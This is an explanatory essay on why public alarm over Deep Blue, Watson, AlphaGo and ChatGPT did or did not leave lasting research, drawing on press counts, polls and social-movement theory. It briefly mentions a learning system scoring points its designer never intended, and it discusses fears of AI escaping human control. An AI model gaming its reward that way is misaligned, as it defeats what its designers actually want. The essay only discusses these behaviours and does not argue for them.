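# Why some waves of public alarm about AI became research fields and others faded

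## What makes a wave of alarm, and what makes a research field?

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) has come in bursts since the 1990s, often just after a machine publicly did something that people had thought required a human mind. A wave of alarm is a burst of press coverage and public worry that follows an identifiable event. Some waves had almost no lasting effect, while others contributed to research that continues today, especially in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control.

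On May 11, 1997, in New York, Deep Blue, an IBM computer that only played chess, won the last game of a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to take the match 3½ to 2½. Its special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand.

IBM also built Watson, which in February 2011 beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson broke each clue into parts, found candidate answers in a large store of text, scored them against the evidence, and pressed the buzzer only when its best answer scored high enough. Many more people earn a living by finding answers in documents than by playing chess.

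In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his era, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought two years earlier, built the program. Go has far too many possible moves for the kind of search Deep Blue used. AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to examine more closely. The networks learned to do this from human games, and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

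OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on November 30, 2022, and anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. The chatbot had a million users within days, according to *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025). Search data in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) show that public interest in AI as a whole jumped right after the launch.

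### Telling the outcomes apart

At most, a wave of alarm leaves behind a research field, which is a body of work with its own problems, paid positions, recurring funding, training routes and meetings that continues after press attention falls. An alarm counts as absorbed when an existing discipline takes up its questions, and as faded when it leaves no new research positions, funding or venues after coverage declines.

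People can keep arguing about these labels unless they decide in advance what to look for and when. Five years after the event is a reasonable time to look, because by then a three-year grant has run out and funders have had to decide whether to pay for more work.

| Five years on | Research field | Absorbed | Faded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | Employers hire people for this work under its own name | People do the work under an older discipline's job titles | Nobody holds a post that the alarm created |
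| Funds | At least one funder has renewed or repeated its grants | Money arrives through the older discipline's usual grants | One-off gifts, or none |
| Venues | A conference, journal or yearly workshop of its own | Sessions at the older discipline's meetings | None |
| Publications | A growing share of papers, by authors who work with one another | A topic in the older discipline's journals | Scattered essays |

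The first two rows should count for most. A workshop takes its organizers a few weekends and an essay takes less time than that, but a salary or a second grant means that someone kept paying when they could have stopped.

A subject can be a research field before it has its own conference. In May 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described AI safety as a nascent community with no independent conference. But AI safety already had dedicated labs that employed researchers, and safety workshops had become a regular part of the big AI conferences.

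Raw counts of papers mislead too, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers that a set of AI conferences accepted. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. AI safety grew by both measures over the same years, from 34 papers to 1,282 and from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total.

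Co-authorship is a subtler sign that a field has formed. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) studied networks that link authors who have written papers together. In a young subject, authors form small, separate clusters. Once shared concepts and techniques let people collaborate widely, the clusters join into one network that includes most authors. An alarm absorbed by an existing field should produce no new network of this kind, because the people working on it already belong to an older one.

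All such measures probably undercount AI safety research, so conference counts are best treated as a minimum. The field's researchers have built what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls a "parallel universe" for training, funding and publishing, much of it outside universities. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says one reason is that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

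The five-year marks fall in May 2002, February 2016, March 2021 and November 2027. The last has not come yet, so any verdict on ChatGPT is provisional. A post or fund counts only if it was created after the event, so work already funded in 2015 does not count for AlphaGo.

### Why attention fades

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs published "Up and Down with Ecology", an essay on why the public takes up problems and drops them. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of it. Downs described a cycle with five stages:

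1. In the pre-problem stage the problem exists and some experts are already worried, but the public is not.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, usually after some dramatic event. It comes with euphoria, because people assume that enough effort will solve the problem soon.
3. People then realize the cost. A solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, often because the source of the trouble also benefits millions. (Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and traffic jams and also lets people travel.)
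4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it frightens them, and some get bored, while another issue is entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with less attention and occasional revivals.

Alarm fades by default because cost and boredom are enough to end it, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Downs thought the cycle fitted problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are unexciting or have stopped being exciting. A feared machine fits this description closely. Kasparov was the only person Deep Blue hurt in 1997, IBM and its customers stood to gain, and the match was over in nine days.

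There is a loophole in the fifth stage, though. Downs noticed that the institutions and programs people set up during the peak almost always persist after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded for its War on Poverty. (Congress replaced it with a successor agency in 1975, so "persist" can be a loose word.)

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by coding 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity fell after the peak but, across five areas, remained on average 66 percent higher than before it. That average is less reliable than it looks. For defense, which peaked in the 1940s, the "before" period covers only 1933 to 1939. Transportation hardly rose at all, with 16 or 17 percent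 of its activity in each decade before the peak and 19 percent in the decade after. The overall increase still supports Downs, and so does the later history of the environment as an issue. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* found that pollution had largely dropped off the public's list of biggest problems while support for environmental protection held up.

Peters and Hogwood also compared their counts with opinion polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Organizational activity can evidently peak well after public concern does, so five years is a somewhat strict test.

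Downs's essay suggests that attention will fall every time, and that what remains depends on what people set up while it was high. He gives much less explanation of why people set something up in one case and not in another.

### Who pays, and who joins

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted the standard sociological view that protest movements grow when grievances do, because several studies had found little evidence of the link. They instead assumed that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement that has good organization and an established elite behind it. The quoted words come from two earlier sociologists, Turner and Killian, who called the assumption extreme. In McCarthy and Zald's view, movements differ in their resources: money, labor, facilities and legitimacy.

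McCarthy and Zald's best example is Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. A lobbying group created by the trade unions organized senior citizens to campaign for it after the bill was already before Congress, so the campaign groups did not grow out of senior citizens' own complaints. McCarthy and Zald concluded more generally that many movements depend on "conscience constituents", supporters who give money or time but do not stand to benefit directly, and that the more these supporters have to spare, the more organizations will appear, however poor the intended beneficiaries are.

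For AI, the theory implies that the loudness of an alarm should matter fairly little compared with who had uncommitted money at the time and whether any organization existed to receive it.

Critics have challenged the assumption of constant discontent. Arthur (2009), in *Resurrecting Smelser*, grants that people always have grievances but points out that the content changes, and that an event can suddenly impose a new one, as the Tea Act of 1773 did on the American colonists. A televised defeat by a machine seems to be such an event. Walder (2009), in *Political Sociology and Social Movements*, objects instead that resource mobilization replaced the old question of why movements want what they want with the question of how they get organized. That objection applies here because money might explain why a field exists without explaining why it studies loss of control rather than, say, unemployment.

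Protest movements also differ from scientific research. Frickel and Gross (2005) applied the approach to scholarship in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They defined a scientific/intellectual movement as an organized and contentious effort to change what a discipline studies or how it studies it. Under this definition, a program that meets no resistance is ordinary research. They offered four propositions.

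A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars object to the main tendencies of their discipline. Such scholars can survive a dispute that might end a junior scholar's career. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, gives the example of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the dominant theorist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how ordinary people make sense of daily life.

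A research field also depends on resources, mainly money, jobs and chances to publish. A doctoral student who finds a new research program entirely convincing may still leave it because no department will hire anyone who works on it.

Movements also do better when they have places where members repeatedly meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and graduate departments. The AI safety community has added some of its own, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web forums, career advising and prize competitions among the community's core sites.

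The last proposition is that success depends on framing the movement's ideas in terms of what people in the discipline already care about. A programmer will probably shrug at a warning that computers may one day enslave humanity, but will recognize a bug on hearing that a learning system found a way to score points its designer never intended.

The blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that the theory is a list of favorable conditions, with little on how they worked in any particular case, and that "general theory" is too grand a name for it. That seems right, and the proposition about resources is close to a truism. The propositions about status and framing are more useful because they could easily turn out to be false.

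The theories give different accounts of what followed the four machines. If Downs is right, it is no surprise that interest faded after Deep Blue, and we need to explain why anything lasted after AlphaGo and ChatGPT. If McCarthy and Zald are right, a rich donor who cared enough in 1997 could have created a research field by 2002, regardless of press coverage. Frickel and Gross would doubt that, because they think the donor would also have needed respected computer scientists who had a complaint and could reach students.

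### Four causes and only four cases

This history suggests four candidate causes, including funders and organizations that already existed when the event happened. Those organizations, together with available people and money, make up institutional readiness, the ability to turn attention into lasting work. A third cause is tractability, meaning how far researchers can turn a worry into problems on which they can make progress that others can check. Tractability is somewhat related to framing and to Downs's third stage, where people find out what a solution would cost.

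The fourth is the continued advance of the technology, which none of the three theories properly accounts for. Peters and Hogwood come closest when they remark that nobody could expect World War II to fade away because the public had tired of it. A single event such as a chess match ends, but if machines keep improving, the cause of the alarm in some sense continues.

Comparing a few cases can rule out simple explanations. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the logic with sick schoolchildren. If the lunches were otherwise alike and only the student who ate coleslaw fell ill, the coleslaw is the likely cause. John Stuart Mill, writing in the nineteenth century, called this the method of difference. If four sick students ate quite different lunches with only coleslaw in common, coleslaw is again the likely cause, and Mill called this the method of agreement. Similarly, one loud alarm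 that left no research posts behind is enough to refute the rule that loud alarms create fields. One field that began before a certain funder had spent any money shows that the funder was not necessary for it to begin.

Measuring how much each cause contributed is another matter, because that takes somebody who skipped the coleslaw and ate everything else. Between 1997 and 2022 the money, the organizations, the workable problems and the machines all grew. Suppose, to keep it simple, that each cause stood at 0 for Deep Blue, 1 for Watson, 2 for AlphaGo and 3 for ChatGPT, and that the amount of lasting research R is a weighted sum of funders (F), organizations (O), tractability (T) and progress in the technology (P):

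R = aF + bO + cT + dP

In every case F, O, T and P are the same number, so R is that number times (a + b + c + d). We can therefore estimate only the sum of the weights from the four cases. The histories would be identical whether only funders mattered (a = 1, the rest 0) or all four causes mattered equally (each weight 1/4). Real causes do not rise exactly together, which helps a little, but four observations are still too few to determine four weights and a starting level.

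In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson lists the assumptions needed to infer causes from a handful of cases by Mill's methods: causes determine outcomes rather than just making them more likely, the measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. The last assumption seems especially doubtful here, because money may achieve nothing without problems to spend it on, and good problems may go unstudied without money. The four cases are also not independent, since people whom AlphaGo drew into AI safety were still there when ChatGPT arrived. And all four machines are famous, so we can learn nothing from them about fields that grew without any alarm.

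Single histories also have limits, as Frickel conceded in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, calls the shortage of cases the main difficulty of the comparative method, and his first remedy is to find more. Dates can also rule out some causal explanations, since a grant from 2015 cannot be an effect of a match in 2016.

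## How alarmed were the press and the public, and about what?

Nobody measured public alarm about all four machines in the same way. The longest record comes from one newspaper. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016 to see how often the paper discussed AI, in what tone, and with which hopes and fears.

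### Thirty years of one newspaper

Paying people to read 3 million articles would have cost too much, so Fast and Horvitz kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales. They also marked whether it expressed particular hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, or humans losing control of powerful AI systems. The annotation cost $3,825. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the irrelevant paragraphs and calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

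That share fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" (a slump in the field after inflated promises), and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise sharply in late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Annotators agreed on the mood of an article only about 70 percent of the time, but the gap is probably too wide for their disagreement to explain.

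Even so, some worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Fears for jobs also increased sharply, while hopes that AI would make work easier became less common. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

The loss-of-control figure should be read with some care because it counts a paragraph even if only one of the three annotators marked it as expressing the concern. Fast and Horvitz tested one, two and three votes by hand on a single concern, military uses of AI. With one vote, 81 percent of the labeled paragraphs really expressed the concern (a precision of 0.81), and the rule caught every paragraph known to express it (a recall of 1.00). Two votes raised precision to 1.00 but cut recall to 0.59, and three votes cut recall to 0.18. They chose one vote because many of the concerns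 were rare and a stricter rule would have missed too many mentions.

The perfect recall is an overestimate, as Fast and Horvitz acknowledge, because they searched for missed cases only among paragraphs that at least one annotator had ticked, and a one-vote rule counts all of those. Precision may also be lower for loss of control, because that worry appears only 231 times in thirty years. The annotators made some 24,000 judgments about it, three for each paragraph. If they ticked the box by mistake once in every 200 judgments, about 120 of the 231 mentions would be false.

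The data can support only weak claims about any single year, because a year with four mentions could easily have had two or six by chance. The long trend is more reliable, because mistakes scattered evenly over the years would add about the same amount to the early and late shares, which would make a real increase look smaller. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the annotated paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of loss of control also became more common.

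### Looking for Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue shows up only slightly in the series. Fast and Horvitz list subject tags that were strongly associated with AI articles in each period, and "chess" appears for 1995–1999. But a tag needed only two AI articles to qualify, so the list shows what AI articles were about and gives little evidence of how many there were. The newspaper's coverage of AI had reached its low two years before the match, and Fast and Horvitz report no jump in 1997 or 2011. Their examples do include a 2013 article about Watson helping doctors make diagnoses, which they use to illustrate hopes for healthcare.

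The search terms probably undercount coverage of Deep Blue, because a reporter can describe a chess match between a man and a computer without writing "AI" or "robot", and the annotators never saw paragraphs that used neither word. Still, if the match had started a lasting interest in AI, coverage should have stayed higher afterward. The lasting rise began twelve years after Deep Blue and more than a year before Watson's win.

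Fast and Horvitz say the cause of that rise is unclear, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. If the revival was responsible, general progress in the technology influenced press coverage more than either contest did.

*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022), a second study of newspapers, gives a similar impression. The researchers used software to sort 10,089 *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles on AI and automation, published between 1985 and 2020, into ten topics. They read about a tenth of the articles themselves. Chess against a machine fell under "Sport", the smallest topic, and more than half of the sport articles they read presented the technology as a "helping hand".

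Cools and colleagues named one type of story the "Kasparov syndrome", in which machines are about to outclass people. Their example is about job loss in a parcel department, so the term does not seem to be limited to chess. They also conclude that coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic. Their data support this less well than Fast and Horvitz's do, because two of the three most common frames in their study, "shortcoming" and "conflict", are negative by their own classification.

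### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

The articles Fast and Horvitz studied end two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, too soon to show whether the match had any lasting effect. Cools and colleagues cover the following years. In the two newspapers they studied, articles about AI and work peaked in 2016, at 383, and so did articles about AI and education, at 234. Coverage of both topics later declined.

The timing fits the AlphaGo match, but the subject matter doesn't fit especially well, and 2016 had plenty of other AI news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reviews work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that AI coverage in American and British quality media declined after 2018. Press interest seems to have risen in the middle of the decade and then declined in the way Downs described. None of these counts includes newspapers in South Korea, where the match took place.

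ChatGPT's effect is much easier to see. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* compares coverage on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch. The average number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842. (The study's abstract reports a tenfold increase, but these averages show a little over sixfold.) The share of articles with language about danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons or crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Together, these figures imply that the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because there was more AI news overall.

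AI was also more often described as the source of the danger in the later period. The researchers took 200 danger-related sentences from each period, and two annotators judged whether each one presented AI as the source of the danger or in another role, such as protection against it. One annotator saw AI as the source in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Fraud, abuse and other specific misuses accounted for much of the increase. Sentences that presented AI as a threat without saying what would go wrong roughly doubled.

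The sixfold figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers found their articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, and only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles they collected predate the launch. But the increase is too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

Press attention lasted well beyond the launch of ChatGPT. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 news articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch, and found an early burst of interest in the novelty followed by steadier coverage. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained at least one AI term and at least one word such as "risk", "fear", "threat" or "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly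 sharp increase after 2022.

Shen's rule counts many articles that have nothing to do with danger from AI. It included an article about Harvard's endowment because the article mentioned AI in one place and threats to universities in another. Shen checked 360 articles, the 20 most typical of each of 18 themes, and judged that 165 discussed a harm from AI. Those 360 are not a random sample, so halving the 7.70 percent would not give a reliable estimate, but the true share is probably much lower.

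| Study | Outlets and years | What it counts | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | Articles that discuss AI, as a share of all articles | Low in 1995, sharp rise from late 2009 |
| Cools and colleagues | *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, 1985–2020 | Number of articles on AI and automation, by topic | Articles on work peak in 2016 |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 18 free news sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | Number of articles that mention AI | From 132 to 842 a month |
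| Shen | *Wall Street Journal*, 2012–2025 | Articles with an AI term and a risk word, as a share of all articles | From 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025 |

These measures can't be joined into one series because they use different outlets, search terms and denominators. The study built around ChatGPT also leaves out the *New York Times* because of its paywall. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) is broader, covering 24,827 articles from around the world, but it starts in January 2018, so it has no baseline from before AlphaGo.

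Descriptions of the years from 2012 to 2016 depend partly on the period a study covers. Fast and Horvitz, whose data end in 2016, describe an explosion of interest in AI, while Shen, whose data run to 2025, describes coverage of AI risk before 2016 as low. Both may be right, since they counted different things and an increase that looked enormous in 2016 looks modest beside what came after ChatGPT.

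Researchers also disagree about the tone of recent coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 published studies that found "largely positive evaluations" in most of them. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research center, also found mainstream coverage of generative AI mostly positive. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 that found them more critical than people had assumed. Researchers probably disagree partly about what to measure. An article that mostly welcomes a new product but also warns about it counts both as positive in tone and as containing a warning.

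### Mostly about jobs

Polls have similar gaps. The Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults about AI in the spring of 2015, repeating a question from a 1987 survey by another firm, Cambridge Reports. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults the same questions in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch.

| Percentage of American adults | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
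| AI would do more harm than good | 39 | 42 | 41 |
| About equal harm and good | 29 | 43 | 46 |
| More good than harm | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72 | 73 |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | – | 44 | 55 |

Deep Blue and Watson both appeared in the 28 years between the first two polls. The share of people who expected more harm than good was about the same in both polls. Optimism fell by almost half, though nobody can say when during that period. Fear for humanity's existence rose by 11 percentage points between 2015 and 2023, more than sampling error would easily explain. AlphaGo and ChatGPT both appeared in that interval, so the poll can't separate any effects they had.

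In 2015, 44 percent of Americans were already worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, although only 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and 35 percent had heard nothing. In both years, people who followed AI news closely were about as worried as people who didn't. Many respondents were presumably giving a first reaction to an idea they knew from films, so their answers are some evidence of what people were ready to fear, but weaker evidence of what they were already thinking about.

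Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. After ChatGPT's launch, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The total of 46 percent is lower than the 55 percent Monmouth found with a milder question about an eventual threat. In a related YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

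In a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, 60 percent of people in Britain expected robots and AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36 percent thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The survey almost certainly measured opinion before AlphaGo's match in Seoul rather than a reaction to it, because Business Insider's article on the results, *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), appeared on March 11, only two days after the first game.

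British expectations about jobs seem to have changed little since 2016. In a later survey by King's College London, 41 percent of 2,000 respondents said they were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, six in ten respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* gives the same proportion. The questions differ a little from the one in 2016, so the match may be partly coincidence.

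The best repeated poll is from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the yearly share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The 2022 survey took place in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the jump came over the following months rather than at the launch itself. Even so, no other poll comes closer to measuring a change in opinion during one of the four events. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023, so concern had not faded by June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in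 2026.

In both the Monmouth polls and the 2016 British survey, more people worried about jobs than about human survival. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people worry more about present harms from AI than about future catastrophe, and that reading apocalyptic warnings does not make them forget the present harms.

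Newspapers have similar priorities. Work was the most prominent topic in the 35 years of articles that Cools and colleagues studied. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 50.9 percent of North American news articles and 52.2 percent of European ones mentioned societal risks. Existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, appeared in 6.7 and 9.0 percent, respectively.

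Shen matched 14 themes in the *Wall Street Journal* to a standard list of AI risks. Half fell entirely under social, economic and environmental harm, and none under the safety and failures of AI systems. The matching was automatic and rather crude; it put a theme about schools and students entirely under "malicious actors and misuse". The *Journal* is also a business newspaper, so it naturally focuses on business. Some of the worry in such papers is about money. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on three American newspapers, lists whether the AI boom was a bubble among the main frames of that year's coverage.

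### Did bigger alarms leave more research?

ChatGPT caused the biggest measured wave of public alarm, and AI safety research grew quickly after it. Deep Blue barely shows in the *New York Times* series, and almost no research followed it. If these were the only two cases, the size of a wave would seem to be a good predictor of whether research follows.

The sizes of the Watson and AlphaGo waves are too uncertain for them to serve as middle cases. By 2022, AI safety already had researchers, money and better technology to study, none of which came from ChatGPT's publicity. It is also too early to tell from the ChatGPT wave whether research outlasts alarm, because neither press coverage nor public concern had clearly fallen by the latest counts.

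Deep Blue was also better known than the newspaper series suggests. Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression* reports that about half the people in a poll recognized its name three years after the match. Many people had therefore noticed the machine, though they weren't necessarily alarmed by it, and hardly any research came of that attention.

General worry about AI is an even worse predictor. The share of Americans who expected more harm than good was 39 percent in 1987 and 41 percent in 2023, while AI safety went from practically nothing to a field with its own laboratories. This roughly fits McCarthy and Zald's assumption that discontent is always available and that what becomes of it depends on resources. Arthur's objection that the content of grievances changes also has some support, because fear for humanity's existence increased. Press attention doesn't closely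 track the field's growth either. AI safety had dedicated labs by 2021, after about three years of declining coverage in the quality papers.

The best reason to doubt that the size of the alarm mattered much is what people were alarmed about. If the number of worried people decided which research fields appeared, we would expect a new field devoted to AI and jobs. Instead, AI safety grew up around dangers that include loss of control, which the press mentioned far less often. Economists already studied employment, so a separate field was probably unnecessary. But that means the outcome depended on which disciplines already existed, and nobody could have predicted it by counting worried people.

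## Why did the alarm over Deep Blue leave no research field?

Deep Blue barely registers in yearly counts of newspaper articles, but its match against Kasparov was widely covered in May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that IBM planned a press room for 90 people and that more than 300 journalists were accredited. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". Late-night comedians joked that Deep Blue still couldn't jump over a fence or go on a date.

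A week after the last game, Saletan (1997) sorted the reactions into twenty arguments for the online magazine *Slate*, from crudest to most sophisticated. The first, "Computers are conquering us", was also the most common, according to Saletan. It held that machines had already taken over physical work, such as transportation, and were now taking over mental work. "Most common" is one journalist's impression, since Saletan didn't count articles, but Schaeffer and Plaat had a similar impression. They complained that the press had created "the false image of a technological monster", and that some articles ranked the blow to humanity's self-image with those from Galileo and Darwin.

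The rest of Saletan's list is much calmer. By a rough count, eleven of the twenty arguments give some reason to discount the machine or its win. Only one besides the first treats computers as a threat, on the grounds that they don't need to be creative to take people's jobs. (Phone operators were more intelligent than computers, Saletan noted, but AT&T had still used computers to eliminate 85 percent of them.)

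### "You can never know for sure"

The columnist Charles Krauthammer made a more careful case for alarm in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). Krauthammer cared little about the deciding game, which he put down to a lapse of memory by Kasparov in the opening. What frightened him was the second game. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, where the pieces block one another and there is little to calculate, because computers tended to make aimless moves in such positions. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him to death anyway. Grandmasters said that they would have taken its play for that of a great human player, and Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test for chess. (In Alan Turing's test, a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner can't tell it from a person.)

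Deep Blue's programmers hadn't been aiming for human-like play. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said that Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Krauthammer reasoned that human-like play had emerged from the sheer amount of calculation, much as thought must have emerged from the sheer number of neurons, and he saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't go beyond chess. He expected a more general machine intelligence to take decades, and machines with a will of their own to take perhaps a few centuries more.

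For Krauthammer, the scariest moment came when someone asked Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, about a particular move. Campbell replied that the system searched billions of possibilities and that working out exactly why it had chosen a move would take forever. People could look at various lines of play and get some ideas, he said, but "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Krauthammer added that Deep Blue might choose a different move if it faced the same position again, because its 32 linked computers could exchange messages in a slightly different order. He predicted that such machines would grow beyond human control and even understanding.

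Krauthammer's worry was recognizably about opaque systems, a problem interpretability researchers now try to address by studying what happens inside AI models. Nobody took it up in 1997. In his essay, he told readers to be afraid but proposed no study, rule or institution.

Deep Blue was also a poor example of an opaque machine, because experts could explain quite a lot of what it did. Schaeffer and Plaat reconstructed the reason for the quiet bishop move that most shook Kasparov in the second game. The program usually took three minutes on a move but took about fifteen on this one. Its first choice was a queen move that won material, but its search then showed that Kasparov would get a lot in return. It switched to the bishop move, which kept the gain without giving him that compensation. According to Saletan, a printout of the machine's calculations likewise showed that it had simply searched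 further ahead.

IBM's engineers also had to work out what was happening inside the machine to repair it, but much of their work was ordinary debugging. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes a bug they found about three months before the article appeared: when the program searched far ahead, it sometimes began treating the board as if it had an extra queen. They had no reason to regard this as the start of a new kind of research.

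Kasparov was the person outside IBM who most wanted to know how Deep Blue chose its moves, but his question became a dispute about cheating. He suspected that a human had helped the machine and asked for printouts of its calculations. After the match, he complained that he still hadn't received the full set.

### Why most commentators weren't afraid

Krauthammer was already alarmed before Deep Blue won a match. In February 1996, when Kasparov lost one game to an earlier version but won the match, Krauthammer wrote in Time that the machine had turned quantity into quality and that this was scary. His ten-year-old son disagreed, on the grounds that people had made the machine.

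Many adults gave the same answer in 1997. The *Los Angeles Times* called the computer "still a pawn". Schaeffer and Plaat called Kasparov's loss a triumph for mankind, because people had found a way to create the illusion of intelligence, and compared the Deep Blue team to the magician Harry Houdini. An article in *Prospect* blamed the fear on superstition. It argued that people had read brilliance and intention into a machine that could only produce "the least bad next move", and that they would go on deciding what machines were for, because machines were "our extensions".

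Another common reply was that brute-force search isn't intelligence. Deep Blue could examine far more positions a second than Kasparov, who managed perhaps three, so it could win without understanding anything about chess. Saletan attributed its apparent subtlety to how far ahead it searched. A machine that searches ten moves ahead has to change its plans less often than one that searches four, and observers mistake this consistency for a coherent strategy.

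Saletan thought the wisest commentators were those who called chess a poor test. Chess has 64 squares, 32 pieces, fixed rules and a single goal, which makes it far easier for a computer than running for office or writing a novel.

These replies were mostly right about Deep Blue. They answered Krauthammer much less well, because he feared later, more general machines. He had already granted that Deep Blue only calculated, and that was part of what worried him, since calculation had produced something that looked like judgment. The reply that people built the machine is the weakest, because builders don't always understand what they have built. But anyone who accepted these replies, and so saw Deep Blue as a fast calculator playing an easy game, had little reason to want research into the dangers.

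### IBM and the AI researchers

IBM had good reason to encourage this view. According to Saletan, the company spent around $5 million on the machine, the match and the prize money, and marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's own estimate was $500 million. The match was a bargain by either figure, though the gap between them suggests that nobody could measure the value of publicity very well. IBM was also selling business computers from the same line as Deep Blue, the RS/6000, for jobs such as managing inventories and mailing lists. It needed customers to find the machine impressive but not sinister. C. J. Tan, who led the team, said the victory "shows what technology can do for man".

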